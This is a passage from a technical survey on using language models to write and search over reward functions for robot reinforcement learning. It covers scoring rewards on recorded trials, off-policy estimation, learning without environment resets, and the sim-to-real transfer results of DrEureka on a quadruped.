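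The published settings give the second stage about a million training steps in total and the third 240 million. A robot taking 50 steps a second could finish the second stage's training in six hours but would need eight weeks for the third. Zhao and colleagues report a total of 9.2 GPU-hours, compared with 36 for CARD, which revises one reward at a time. That comparison is hard to reconcile with their description of the method. The algorithm puts all eight candidates through full training three times, which leaves 23 minutes for each of the 24 runs. At that rate, CARD's 36 hours would cover more than 90 runs, although CARD is designed to need only a few. Elsewhere, however, they write that only a small subset of candidates reaches full training.

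The scheme depends on low-compute tests ranking rewards in the same order as full training. Zhao and colleagues propose to check this with rank correlations between the stages, but the evidence they present is that the scores from each stage have a similar distribution, which could be true even if the rankings were opposite. The gain from the second stage is better evidence, at least for this task. Crowd navigation is probably a favorable case, because a disc that can move in any direction will sometimes reach its goal after very little training, which gives the search both successes and collisions to compare. On the cabinet task, Wu and colleagues had no such outcomes to compare at update 500.

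Another approach removes the training run altogether. Xu, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *InterEvolve*, train one policy for a humanoid robot in advance, on many kinds of movement and object handling, and then freeze it. The policy takes an extra input, a list of numbers $z$ that selects its behavior. To find the right $z$ for a new reward, they use what is known as a forward-backward model. It consists of two learned functions, written here as $f$ and $b$, whose product $f(s,a,z)^\top b(s')$ estimates how much the robot will visit state $s'$ in the future if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then behaves according to $z$. Multiplying by the reward in each state and adding up gives the expected future reward:

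$$Q(s,a) \approx f(s,a,z)^\top z_r, \qquad z_r = \mathbb{E}\left[r(s')\,b(s')\right].$$

The reward function appears only in $z_r$, an average over states. So the program runs the new reward code on a fixed set of stored states, computes the average (with extra weight on high-reward states), and passes the result to the policy as $z$. This requires no new trials or learning.

Trials are still needed to find out whether the resulting behavior accomplishes the task. In each round, the language model proposes several reward programs, which can have stages such as approaching a box, gripping it and carrying it. A numerical optimizer uses 192 simulated trials to tune the constants in each valid program, and another 192 trials confirm the best one. At 20 seconds each, 192 trials would take a robot about an hour, compared with 23 days for ROOT's budget.

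This works only for behavior that the frozen policy can already produce in some form. The humanoid's training data did not include rotating a box on the spot, and it failed at this task with a human-written reward. The search found a reward program that made it walk around the box while pulling. Earlier models of this type observed only the robot's body, so two rewards that differed only in where the box should go could produce the same behavior. Xu and colleagues had to add information about objects and train on it. The method thus still requires a large amount of training in simulation, but only once. The search also took place in simulation, using a test based on the exact state of the body and box, before the finished skills ran on a physical humanoid.

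In *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (Kumar, 2026), a language model writes the robot's controller as ordinary code instead of searching for a reward. It rewrites the controller after each trial, using images and measurements from that trial, so each revision needs only one trial. On three simulated tasks with a robot arm, the final controllers succeeded in 100%, 100% and 91% of trials. The 91% was for stacking cubes, where the model correctly identified that the gripper was touching the lower cube, but none of its revisions prevented the contact. For motions that a person could imagine programming by hand, this method needs far fewer trials than training hundreds of policies. It is less promising for a task like spinning a pen, because nobody knows how to write the controller.

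### Scoring a reward on recorded trials

A reward function is only code, so a computer can run it on recordings of old trials at almost no cost. CARD uses this to decide whether a revised reward deserves a training run. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, call a reward function order-preserving if it scores every successful recording above every failed one. The score of a recording $\tau$ with $|\tau|$ steps is

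$$\bar{R}(\tau) = \frac{1}{|\tau|}\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t ,$$

the discounted reward divided by the number of steps. In practice they accept a reward if it gets at least about 80% of the comparisons right. If it fails, CARD skips training and tells the language model how often successes outscored failures, with the details of two recordings.

The recordings come from CARD's own earlier training runs, so the first candidate always needs training, and the check can't compare anything until some trial has succeeded. After a first attempt and two revisions, CARD's rewards matched or beat expert-written ones on 10 of 12 simulated manipulation tasks. Removing the feedback from recordings lowered performance on the three tasks where Sun and colleagues tried it. They measure the savings in tokens processed by the language model, about 14,000 per task against Eureka's 663,000. This doesn't measure how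 many training runs the check avoided.

Trials usually end at success, so failures tend to be longer and can accumulate more reward. Dividing by length corrects for this, but it can also hide a reward that favors failure, because the policy in training maximizes the undivided sum. For example, a success might last 20 steps and earn 1 per step, while in a failure the gripper hovers near the object for 200 steps and earns 0.9 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, CARD's score is 0.91 for the success and 0.39 for the failure, so the reward passes. But the discounted sums are 18 and 78, so a policy trained on this reward does best by hovering. The check misses this even though the hovering trial was among the recordings.

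Yang and colleagues ran a similar check with a physical robot. Their method first trains policies on 14 simulated two-handed tasks under many different weightings of reward terms and records how the weights affect fitness. It uses these results to build a graph of which terms contribute to success, which then guides the language model when it writes rewards for new tasks. On six unseen simulated tasks, the average success rate was 0.85 with no rounds of revision. When the language model instead guessed the graph from the task description, the rate was 0.09. The method is "zero-shot" only in the sense that it doesn't revise its rewards. The model still writes 16 candidates per task, and choosing the best of them would take 16 training runs and a fitness function.

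For the physical test, people steered a real robot by remote control through three tasks (picking up a cube, lifting a pot and opening scissors), with 25 successes and 25 failures in each. Yang and colleagues computed the share of success–failure pairs in which the reward function gave the success a higher average reward per step. This measure, known as AUC, is 50% for a reward function that scores attempts at random.

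| Reward written | Cube | Pot | Scissors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the task description alone | 62.5% | 47.9% | 51.3% | 53.9% |
| With the graph as guidance | 99.6% | 95.3% | 94.5% | 96.5% |

With 25 recordings on each side, a reward that guessed at random would typically score within about 8 points of 50%, so even the 62.5% is not clear evidence of skill. The rewards written with the graph are clearly better at recognizing success on real recordings. Yang and colleagues go further and conclude that these rewards remain "valid on physical hardware." But they did not train a policy on the robot, partly to avoid risking the hardware, so the test cannot show what a robot would learn from these rewards.

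Recordings test a reward function only on behavior that somebody has recorded. Training favors whatever behavior earns the most reward, including behavior that no person steering a robot would think of. Yang and colleagues describe a simulated scissors task in which the language model rewarded the opening between the blades. This term would score a careful, successful human demonstration well and a failed one badly, but the trained policy held the scissors slightly open and collected reward without finishing the task. By their count, 10.4% of the reward functions that Eureka generated on 20 such tasks produced policies that earned high reward but failed the task.

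The reward function that EvoNav's search starts from has a similar flaw, apparently by accident. It gives 10 for arriving and −20 for a collision. At every other step, the published code returns

$$2\,(d-\ell),$$

where $d$ is the robot's previous distance from its starting point and $\ell$ is the length of its last step. The distance to the goal does not appear. In recordings of robots that head for their goals, distance from the start grows as they make progress, so the formula could rank many of them sensibly. But a policy trained on it would do well to walk eight meters in any free direction and stand still. Each step there earns 16, more than the single payment of 10 for arriving, which would also end the trial. EvoNav goes on to rewrite this function, and its later stages train policies, where such behavior would show up as trials that run out of time.

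CARD partly closes this gap by adding the trials from each new training run to its recordings, so that an exploit found in one round counts as a failure in the next. The Gran Turismo work similarly filters rewards using preferences between recorded behaviors. These checks can save training runs by rejecting bad rewards early. For each reward that passes, a policy must still be trained and tested, which requires new trials on a physical system.

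### Estimating fitness from logged data

The remaining possibility is to estimate $F$ for a new policy from old trials, without running the policy. Hospitals have long records of treatment decisions and outcomes, and companies that use robots have logs of what the robots did. A program could train a policy on such a log by computing the candidate reward for every recorded step. It is hard to tell how good that policy is, because the log contains the results of choices the policy did not make.

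The standard correction is importance weighting. Let $\mu(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the old policy chose action $a$ in state $s$, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ the same for the new one. With $n$ logged trials, each with a known outcome $y_i$ (say, 1 for success), the estimate is

$$\hat{F}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, y_i, \qquad w_i = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid s_t)} .$$

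A trial gets more weight if the new policy would have been more likely than the old policy to make the same choices. The estimate is exactly right on average if the old policy sometimes took every action the new one might take and the log records everything that influenced the old policy's choices.

But the weights are products, and products over many steps become extremely uneven. The second moment, which is the average of the squared weight, measures this unevenness. If it is 1.1 at each step and the steps are independent, it is $1.1^{100}$ after 100 steps, or about 14,000. Roughly 14,000 logged trials then give as much information about the new policy as one real trial of it. This happens even though a per-step value of 1.1 means the two policies are very similar. For a single motor command with normally distributed noise, it means a shift of less than a third of a standard deviation.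 A 20-second robot trial at 50 steps a second has 1,000 steps, and at the same per-step value its second moment is a 42-digit number.

Other estimators avoid the long product by using the log to learn a model of the environment or of future outcomes. Their estimates vary less, but they are wrong wherever the learned model is wrong, which is most likely in situations the old policy rarely reached.

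A doctor may adjust a treatment every few hours rather than 50 times a second, so there are fewer decisions to weight. Over 20 decisions, a second moment of 1.1 per decision grows only to 6.7. But a new treatment policy is worth testing because it differs from current practice, and a larger difference raises the second moment. At 1.5 per decision, it exceeds 3,000 over the same 20 decisions. Hospital records also leave out some of what the doctor saw. If doctors gave a drug mainly to patients who looked worse than their charts suggest, the drug will appear harmful in the log, and weighting by recorded states will not correct for this.

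A search over reward functions adds to these errors because it picks the policy with the highest estimate out of dozens. When a few logged trials carry most of the weight, the search may pick a policy just because it matches the treatments given to a few patients who happened to recover.

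## What goes wrong when the environment cannot be reset

Each candidate reward needs new trials, and every trial changes the environment. A reset undoes the change. During training, this lets the policy practice again. For example, after a robot has placed a cup on a shelf, somebody returns the cup to the table. During a search, resets also give all candidates the same start, so that differences between their scores reflect the reward functions. Most research on learning without resets deals with practice, but even when a robot can practice without them, it may still be impossible to compare two rewards fairly.

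### Practice without resets

*Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes this setting formally. The environment draws a starting state once, and every later state follows from the agent's actions. At each step $t$, the learning algorithm produces an action $a_t$ and a policy $\pi_t$, its best current attempt at the task. The action doesn't have to come from that policy. For example, a robot learning to close a door must also spend time opening it so that it can practice closing it again.

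Deployed evaluation tests each $\pi_t$ in separate trials from the normal starting states and adds up how far it falls short of the best policy $\pi^*$:

$$D = \sum_t \left( J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_t) \right),$$

where $J$ is the expected discounted reward in a test. Continuing evaluation has no separate tests. It averages the reward the agent collects over its whole life:

$$C = \lim_{h \to \infty} \frac{1}{h}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{h} r_t\right].$$

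Deployed evaluation suits a robot that trains in a workshop and then works elsewhere. Continuing evaluation suits a robot that learns on the job, such as one that keeps a house clean. Eureka's fitness function is a form of deployed evaluation, while Singh and colleagues' 2009 version is closer to continuing evaluation.

The formalism also allows somebody to intervene, with a small probability $\epsilon$ at each step, and reset the environment to a fresh starting state, so the agent works alone for $1/\epsilon$ steps on average. Simulated training usually resets every 100 to 1,000 steps. Sharma and colleagues consider 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps between interventions reasonable for a robot, which is about three to 28 hours at ten steps a second.

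A state is irreversible if no sequence of the agent's actions leads back from it. For example, a robot arm can't retrieve a block that it has pushed off the table, though it can reopen a door. A person can pick up the block in a second, so this kind of irreversible state takes only a little human attention to fix, unlike one in which a cup has broken.

### How much learning suffers

To measure the effect, Sharma and colleagues built EARL, a benchmark of six simulated environments that reset only every 100,000 to 400,000 steps. The table shows the final policy's score, out of 1, on the three tasks that reward only success, when tested from the normal starting states.

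| Training | Move a mug | Close a door | Insert a peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent resets | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rare resets, ordinary algorithm | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Rare resets, second policy returns to the start | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Rare resets, second policy seeks unfamiliar states | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Rare resets, algorithm chooses its own practice starts | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.02 |

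The special methods make up for the missing resets with the mug and the door but do not help with the peg, which tended to get stuck around the goal box.

Part of the problem is numerical. The learning algorithm estimates the value of each state from its estimate for the next one, and without resets this chain of estimates becomes very long and unstable. When Sharma and colleagues artificially cut the chain every 1,000 steps, a simulated running robot learned normally again. The same fix failed for a simulated fish that had to swim to a target, because the fish must leave the target before it can practice reaching it again.

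An agent that is never reset has little reason to leave a high-reward state, so it may not learn to reach that state from elsewhere. In *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017), an agent learning to catch a ball in a cup caught it once and then kept it there, collecting the maximum reward at every step. It never learned to catch a ball that started below the cup. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2020) found the same pattern with a simulated hand. The object stayed close to its goal during training, but the final policies did badly from other positions. This pattern would mislead a reward search that relies on training statistics, because a report like Eureka's would show high, steady reward for a policy that can barely do the task.

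When learning without resets does succeed, the policies can be more robust because their training covered a wider range of states. On the mug task, Sharma and colleagues tested policies from random starting positions across the table. The policy trained with frequent resets lost 37.4% of its performance, while two trained with rare resets lost 2% and 14.3%.

### Policies that undo the task

Eysenbach and colleagues train two policies that take turns. The forward policy attempts the task, and the reset policy tries to return to a starting state and earns its own reward for doing so. Training the reset policy also produces $Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a)$, an estimate of how well that policy will do if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. If the reset reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, this estimate is roughly the probability of a successful reset.

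As a safety check, the algorithm compares $Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a)$ with a threshold before each forward action. If the value is too low, it blocks the action and hands control to the reset policy. A person resets the environment only after the reset policy has failed a set number of times. In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut these manual resets by 78% without slowing learning. On a simulated puck-pushing task, the method eventually matched ordinary training with half as many manual resets. For a simulated robot running along a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many and ended with a higher reward.

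Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their safety check can't steer the agent away from a dangerous state until the agent has visited that state or a similar one, so a robot would have to break some glasses before it learned which movements break them. Their method also treats every manual reset as equally bad, whether the robot has broken a glass or pushed a block out of reach. They ran all their experiments in simulation, where code can check whether a reset has worked.

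Zhu and colleagues object that returning to a single starting state makes practice too narrow. Their system, R3L, alternates between a task policy and a perturbation policy, which is rewarded for reaching unfamiliar states. A classifier trained on example images of success supplies the task reward, and a separate network compresses the camera images into a simpler description. In their tests without resets, ordinary learning from images failed even when the reward was exact.

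A version of R3L without the image compression also worked on a physical three-fingered hand. After training alone for 17 hours, the hand could turn a valve to within 15 degrees of a target from nearly all starting positions. After five hours on a second task, it could slide abacus beads to within 2 centimeters of a target. The hand learned both tasks without human resets, but neither the valve nor the beads on their rod can leave its reach. Zhu and colleagues tested the harder task of repositioning a loose object only in simulation.

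### A guarantee and its assumptions

Nguyen and Cheng (2023), in *Provable Reset-free Reinforcement Learning by No-Regret Reduction*, prove that an agent can make resets increasingly rare. Each trial $k$ starts from the state $s_k$ in which the last one ended, unless that trial needed a reset. They write it as a constrained problem,

$$\max_{\pi} V_r^{\pi}(s_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c^{\pi}(s_k) \le 0,$$

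where $V_r$ is the expected reward and $V_c$ is the probability of entering a state that needs a reset. The constraint therefore asks for no resets at all.

They solve the whole sequence of problems as a game between two players. One player chooses policies to maximize $V_r - \lambda V_c$, and the other adjusts $\lambda$, which acts as the price of a reset. If both players learn well, the agent's total shortfall in reward and its total number of resets both grow more slowly than the number of trials. For environments whose rewards and transitions are linear in $d$ known features, Nguyen and Cheng give an algorithm for which both totals grow at most in proportion to

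$$\sqrt{d^3 H^4 K},$$

apart from logarithmic factors, where $H$ is the number of steps in a trial and $K$ the number of trials.

Even with the constants left out, the formula guarantees less than one reset per trial only once $K$ exceeds $d^3H^4$. With ten features and 100 steps per trial, that is 100 billion trials. An actual robot might do far better than this worst case, but an engineer can't use the theorem to estimate how many resets to plan for.

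The proof also assumes that, from every starting state the agent meets, some policy can avoid a reset. Nguyen and Cheng show that assuming this for the first starting state alone isn't enough, because for any learning algorithm they can then construct an environment in which resets never become rare. The guarantee therefore covers an agent that learns to avoid avoidable failures while someone restores a workable state after each one.

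### Results in 2026

Many robots now start from large pretrained models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *CRONOS* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two such models, OpenVLA and SpatialVLA, could improve by reinforcement learning with few resets. Each simulated task involves putting an object on a plate or similar target. Several tasks share a table, so without a reset, an object dropped in one task is still out of place in the next. With a reset before every task, both models reached 65% success. With a reset every four tasks, they reached 37% and 25%, and with one every 32 tasks, 0% and 2%.

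Part of the problem was the robot's pose. The demonstrations used in pretraining usually begin with the arm in a fixed position, but here each task began with the arm wherever the last task had left it. Automatically returning the arm to its starting position raised SpatialVLA's success rate by 25 percentage points when the environment was reset every four tasks, and by 10 points when it was reset every 32.

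The objects were harder to deal with. The success rate peaked after every scene reset and then fell as objects scattered, until some lay beyond the robot's reach. When Wu, Fang and colleagues reset the scene whenever objects were out of reach, SpatialVLA's success rate rose from 14% to 64%. A learned reset in the style of *Leave no Trace* did no better than rare periodic resets, and the model could not learn any task with a version of R3L's perturbation policy. The researchers explain that learning to move objects back is as hard as learning the original task, and that the robot can still lose an object while learning to do so.

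Resetting only hopeless scenes remained the best method when every method had the same budget of 1,000 resets. However, the program recognizes a hopeless scene by reading exact positions from the simulator. On a real table, a person would still have to fetch the object, though the finding is useful for deciding when to call one.

Choosing tasks that undo each other has worked on hardware. Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, cite a 2021 experiment by Gupta and colleagues in which a robot hand trained for more than 60 hours without human resets. In Telrandhe and Sharma's own setup, one policy puts a cube in a tray and another takes it out. *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) uses vision-language models to run the practice loop, and it describes another system in which a second robot resets and protects a humanoid as it learns. But *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an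 Integration Problem* (2026) notes that EARL's tests still include occasional external resets, so they don't show how learning would go without any.

### Candidates that inherit each other's mess

The benchmarks above remove resets from training but keep them for testing, since resetting a simulator takes no effort. A reward search in a real home would have to run its tests without resets too.

Let $f(\pi, s)$ be the expected score of policy $\pi$ in a trial that starts from state $s$. With resets, fitness is the average of $f$ over the normal starting distribution $\rho$. Without them, candidate $k$'s policy starts from some other distribution $d_k$, which depends on what all the earlier candidates did. Its measured score is

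$$\hat F_k = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_k}[f(\pi_k, s)] = F(\pi_k) + b_k,$$

where $b_k$ is the advantage or handicap from its inherited start. The difference between two candidates' scores then includes $b_k - b_j$, and the scores alone can't separate this from a difference in quality. The inherited state also affects training, so $\pi_k$ itself may be worse than the policy the same reward would have produced from a fresh start.

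The carry-over can raise or lower later candidates' scores. If one candidate's policy puts all the toys in the box, the next can stand still and score full marks for a tidy room. If a policy breaks a cup in its last trial, its own score hardly suffers, but every later candidate has one fewer cup to put away. A language model given these scores would attribute them to the reward code, so it might keep a reward that taught the robot nothing or rewrite a good one.

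When candidates are tested one after another in the same environment, irreversible damage by earlier candidates can lower the scores of later ones. Suppose each candidate has an independent 5% chance of permanently ruining the environment. Candidate $k$ then starts in an intact environment with probability $0.95^{k-1}$, which is about 46% for the last of 16 candidates. If nobody can succeed in a ruined environment, a policy with a true success rate of 70% has an expected score of 32% when tested sixteenth, lower than that of a 40% policy tested first.

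The handicap grows over a longer search. The last of 80 candidates has a 1.7% chance of starting in an intact environment, or 45% if the risk of damage is only 1% per candidate. A search that returns its best-scoring reward would therefore favor early candidates, although the later ones are supposed to be improvements.

This argument rests on definitions, not on measurements of a reward search without resets. The closest measurements come from Telrandhe and Sharma's arm, whose policies no longer change. The policy that puts the cube in the tray succeeded in 10 of 10 trials when a person set up the start of each trial, but in 28 of 47 during unattended operation. Before they programmed the arm to return to its usual pose between trials, the policy failed five times out of five, so a search that tested it only at that stage would have rejected it.

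The same experiment suggests that carry-over from one attempt to the next can be mild. After a failed attempt to put the cube in the tray, the next attempt succeeded 8 times out of 13, about the usual rate. By then the arm was returning to the same pose each time, and a person was retrieving cubes that had gone out of reach.

Researchers who evolve robot controllers have long faced a similar problem, because they often test many controllers in turn on one robot. Floreano's *Reducing Human Design and Increasing Adaptability in Evolutionary Robotics* describes early controllers that drove a small wheeled robot into a wall, where the next controller would have had to start, so the robot moved at random for a few seconds between tests. In *Embedded Evolutionary Robotics*, Montanier and Bredeche (2009) give each controller an unscored recovery period and sometimes retest the current best one,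 replacing its old score. In one run, a retest showed that a controller had scored well only by luck. For their final comparison, they started every controller from the same six positions in a simulator. These remedies suit a robot in a walled arena, where a few seconds of driving can undo almost anything the previous controller did.

### Substitutes for a common start

Random ordering stops the search from systematically favoring one candidate within a batch. Companies use a similar method, called a switchback experiment, when they can test only one thing at a time, such as a new pricing rule for a whole city. The design has to allow for carry-over from earlier treatments. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) assumes that each outcome depends only on the current treatment and those in the previous $m$ periods. The tests in *Randomization Tests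 in Switchback Experiments* (2026) are likewise valid only if the carry-over period is correctly specified. A limited carry-over period is plausible for ride prices, since the effect of a surge typically fades within an hour or two, but the effect of a broken cup lasts for the rest of the experiment.

In the 5% example, random ordering gives every candidate in a batch of 16 the same 70% chance of an intact start. That is fair on average, but each search uses only one order, and the best candidate still has a 30% chance of starting in a ruined environment. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) describes balanced designs, originally from farm trials, in which every treatment appears equally often in each period and on each unit. A reward search can't balance candidates across batches this way, because the language model writes the second batch only after seeing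 the results of the first.

In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) consider a player who repeatedly chooses among options and suffers a loss each time. For any strategy, they construct an environment in which the first choice fixes all later losses. The player can then lose an amount proportional to the number of rounds when another first choice would have led to no loss. The usual measure of regret is still zero, because it compares choices only from the situation the player has already created. Nguyen and Cheng's guarantee similarly compares policies from the starting states that the agent has produced, so it does not count lasting damage that is too mild to require a reset.

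Arora and colleagues also prove a positive result for environments in which only the last $m$ choices matter. The player holds each choice for many more than $m$ rounds, so that old choices affect only a small part of each average. For example, if a candidate's effects last 10 trials and each candidate gets 100, carry-over affects at most a tenth of its trials, and the designer can discard those. Tests take longer, but this would work when the carry-over is scattered toys that the next policy soon rearranges.

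To check whether the environment has changed, the designer can rerun one fixed reference policy after each candidate. If that policy succeeds in 90% of trials in an intact environment and 70% in a damaged one, telling the two apart by the usual statistical standard takes about 60 trials in each, and those trials can themselves change the environment. When the reference policy's score falls, the designer knows that later scores are suspect but not how to correct them, because the same damage can affect policies differently. For example, a loose drawer handle hurts a policy that pulls the drawer open but not one that pushes it shut.

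Using several copies of the environment offers more protection. With 16 copies, every candidate in the first round gets a fresh copy. If each copy is used for one candidate per round, it has an 81% chance ($0.95^4$) of being intact at the start of the fifth round. A single environment has a 1.7% chance of being intact when the last of 80 candidates is tested. The copies have to be similar, though. Two robots of the same model differ in wear and calibration, and two homes or patients differ much more, so each candidate would need to be tested on several of them.

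**A learned reset** could give candidates a common start if the designer trains it first and then stops changing it. If it keeps improving during the search, as in *Leave no Trace*, later candidates get better starts than earlier ones. *Leave no Trace* also uses a safety check to block dangerous actions. When the check intervenes, the score reflects both the candidate and the check, and the policy may be unsafe without it. R3L's perturbation policy varies the starting states, which helps training, but a fair comparison then needs more trials.

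The reset policy also needs a reward function. For the robot on the cliff, Eysenbach and colleagues wrote one that combined distance from the start, whether the robot was standing, and a penalty for effort. A language model could write such a function, but comparing versions would require starting each from an equally messy room, which again requires a reset. The robot also needs a way to check that the reset worked. Eysenbach and colleagues left this problem open for real robots, where a program has to infer from noisy sensors whether the scene matches the starting state. Telrandhe and Sharma had to correct their cube detector three times before it was reliable, partly because a cube carried through the air could look as if it were already in the tray.

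## Searching in a simulator and deploying on a real robot

The usual way to get a language model's reward function onto a robot is to run the whole search in simulation and transfer only the finished policy. The search then maximizes fitness in the simulator $M$, while the user wants fitness in the real environment $M^*$. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, write the user's goal as

$$\max_{\mathcal{T},R}\; F_{M^*}\big(\mathcal{A}(M,\mathcal{T},R)\big),$$

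where $R$ is the reward function and $\mathcal{T}$ is a range of physical conditions to simulate. All the training happens in $M$. Only the fitness function refers to the real world, and the search cannot compute it, so it ranks its candidates by $F_M$ instead.

### What choosing by simulated fitness can cost

Suppose that each candidate's simulated and real fitness differ by at most $\varepsilon$. Let $\pi_s$ be the policy with the highest simulated fitness and $\pi_r$ the one with the highest real fitness. Then

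$$F_{M^*}(\pi_s) \;\ge\; F_M(\pi_s)-\varepsilon \;\ge\; F_M(\pi_r)-\varepsilon \;\ge\; F_{M^*}(\pi_r)-2\varepsilon .$$

The first and last steps use the limit on the difference, and the middle step holds because $\pi_s$ won in simulation. Choosing by simulation therefore loses at most $2\varepsilon$. But a small $\varepsilon$ does not protect the ranking, as three invented candidates show:

| Candidate | Simulated success | Real success |
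|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 70% |
| B | 76% | 78% |
| C | 72% | 82% |

No score is off by more than 10 points, but the order is reversed. The search picks A and loses 12 points out of a possible 20.

An error that is the same for every candidate does no harm, because it doesn't change their ranking. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), all five policies scored higher in simulation than on the real robot arm, but both tests ranked them identically. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) reports that the better of two policies in simulation was also better in reality in eight of nine comparisons, although the simulated success rates were off by 31 percentage points on average. In the ninth, the policy that did better in simulation (73.75% versus 37.5%) was only five points worse in reality (35% versus 40%).

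These benchmarks compare a handful of finished policies, whereas a reward search trains dozens or hundreds and keeps the one with the highest simulated score. Large errors in that score are therefore more likely to affect which policy the search keeps.

### Why a search favors simulator errors

A simulated score is the real score plus an error. If real scores and errors are independent and normally distributed, with equal variance across candidates, then on average half of the winner's lead over a typical candidate is error. A bigger search increases both the lead (about 1.8 standard deviations for the best of 16 and 3.0 for the best of 400) and the error in it. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) traces this optimistic bias to a proof about linear programs whose coefficients contain errors.

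Training adds a second source of bias, because reinforcement learning shifts a policy toward whatever behavior the simulator rewards, including physically impossible behavior. The review *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) credits Koos and colleagues with the 2010 hypothesis that the fittest solutions in simulation often depend on phenomena that the simulator models badly.

Simulators can miscalculate contact between objects. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated robot that correctly puts a can in a basket. The physics engine then wrongly computes that the can overlaps the basket wall by about two centimeters, pushes them apart within a single step, and sends the can flying at 22 meters per second. The benchmark counts this as the policy's failure. After Zhou and colleagues fixed the fault, one model succeeded in 98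 of 100 new attempts, up from 89, and the simulator's ranking of five models followed their ranking on a real robot. Because the error lowered the scores of good policies, a search in that simulator could have discarded its best candidate.

Policies can also exploit what the fitness function leaves out. A simulated motor doesn't burn out, so a policy can often raise its score by driving the motors too hard. Ma and colleagues point out that this steers the search toward reward functions without safety terms, because safety terms lower the simulated score.

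In one test, a Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, had to run forward at 2 m/s. Plain Eureka produced a policy that ran at 1.83 m/s in simulation while dragging three feet and a hip along the ground. On the real robot, it fell face-first at the starting line. A policy trained on a more cautious reward reached 1.70 m/s in simulation and 1.21 m/s on the real robot. A search that compared the two policies by simulated speed would choose the one that fell. The bound is too loose to help here either, because with $\varepsilon = 1.83$ it allows a loss of 3.66 m/s, nearly twice the target speed.

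### How DrEureka works

DrEureka adds a request for safe behavior to Eureka's prompt and has the language model design the domain randomization. Domain randomization is a standard technique that varies physical parameters such as friction during simulated training, so that the policy learns to cope with a range of values that should include the real ones.

**The safety instruction** is text that a person writes for each task to tell the language model (GPT-4) that the policy will run on a real robot. For the Go1, it specifies steady movement, a torso height near 0.34 meters, a level body, and legs that move smoothly and stay within their joint limits. The writer can also draw on knowledge of the simulator's faults. For rotating a cube in a robot hand, the instruction specified a speed of only 0.25 radians per second because the simulator sometimes produced absurdly high rotation speeds.

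**The reward search** is Eureka's, with the same settings as before. Fitness still measures only how close the robot's speed is to the target, so safety enters through the reward code that the model writes and not through the ranking. The winning reward for the Go1 was

$$R = e^{-|v-2|}\cdot e^{-5|h-0.34|}\cdot e^{-5g}\cdot L\cdot e^{-0.1\Delta},$$

where $v$ is forward speed, $h$ is torso height, $g$ measures tilt, $\Delta$ is the change from the last action, and $L$ is 0 if any joint is past its limit and 1 otherwise. Because the terms multiply, speed cannot make up for bad posture. A torso 20 centimeters too low costs 63% of the reward, and a joint past its limit costs all of it. The reward from plain Eureka subtracted small penalties for jerky actions and body rotation from a speed term, so a fast, ugly gait still paid well.

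**The reward-aware physics prior** then finds out which physical conditions the policy from this search can tolerate. The algorithm changes one parameter at a time and records the lowest and highest values at which the policy still succeeds:

```python
for parameter in parameters:
    low, high = infinity, -infinity
    for value in search_values[parameter]:
        # every other parameter keeps its default
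        simulator = make_simulator(parameter, value)
        if succeeds(initial_policy, simulator):
            low = min(low, value)
            high = max(high, value)
    allowed_range[parameter] = (low, high)
```

This step needs only simulated trials, with no training. For the Go1, it narrowed the change in gravity from ±10 to ±1 and the maximum random push from 10 to 1, but left friction at its full range of 0 to 10. Even within these ranges, a policy that tolerates low friction and weak motors separately may fail when they occur together. The ranges also describe only where a policy keeps working in simulation, so they contain no information about the real robot.

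The language model then receives the ranges, chooses which parameters to randomize, and usually narrows their ranges further. In one sample, it limited friction to between 0.5 and 5 and gravity changes to ±0.2, on the grounds that small changes in gravity could represent minor slopes. DrEureka samples 16 such configurations independently.

Ma and colleagues trained the final policies with the winning reward under each of the 16 configurations. They tested every one of these policies on the real robot.

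### Results on the real quadruped

The robot ran on a 5-meter track in the laboratory. All rows below except the first two use DrEureka's reward function, so those rows differ only in the randomization.

| Training setup | Real speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Human-designed reward and randomization | 1.32 | 4.17 |
| Plain Eureka, no randomization | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| No randomization | 1.21 | 4.17 |
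| Human-designed randomization | 1.35 | 4.83 |
| Full ranges from the physics prior | 1.43 | 4.33 |
| Random choices within those ranges | 0.98 | 2.81 |
| Language model's choices without the prior | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| DrEureka, average of 16 | 1.66 | 4.64 |
| DrEureka, best of 16 | 1.83 | 5.00 |

The safety instruction produced the biggest single gain, taking the robot from falling over to walking at 1.21 m/s without any randomization. Randomization raised the average to 1.66 m/s. Comparing this average with the human design's 1.32 m/s is fairer than using 1.83 m/s, because the human design did not get 16 attempts. The comparison is still loose, since the human-designed setup trained a policy for a range of speeds and its results varied widely (standard deviation 0.44 m/s).

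Without the physics prior, 15 of the 16 policies moved jerkily and dangerously, and many immediately triggered the motors' power protection. Ma and colleagues scored these 15 as zero. The average speed of 0.09 m/s is consistent with 15 zeros and one policy running at about 1.4 m/s, so GPT-4 apparently found one workable configuration unaided, but identifying it required running 15 unsafe policies on the robot.

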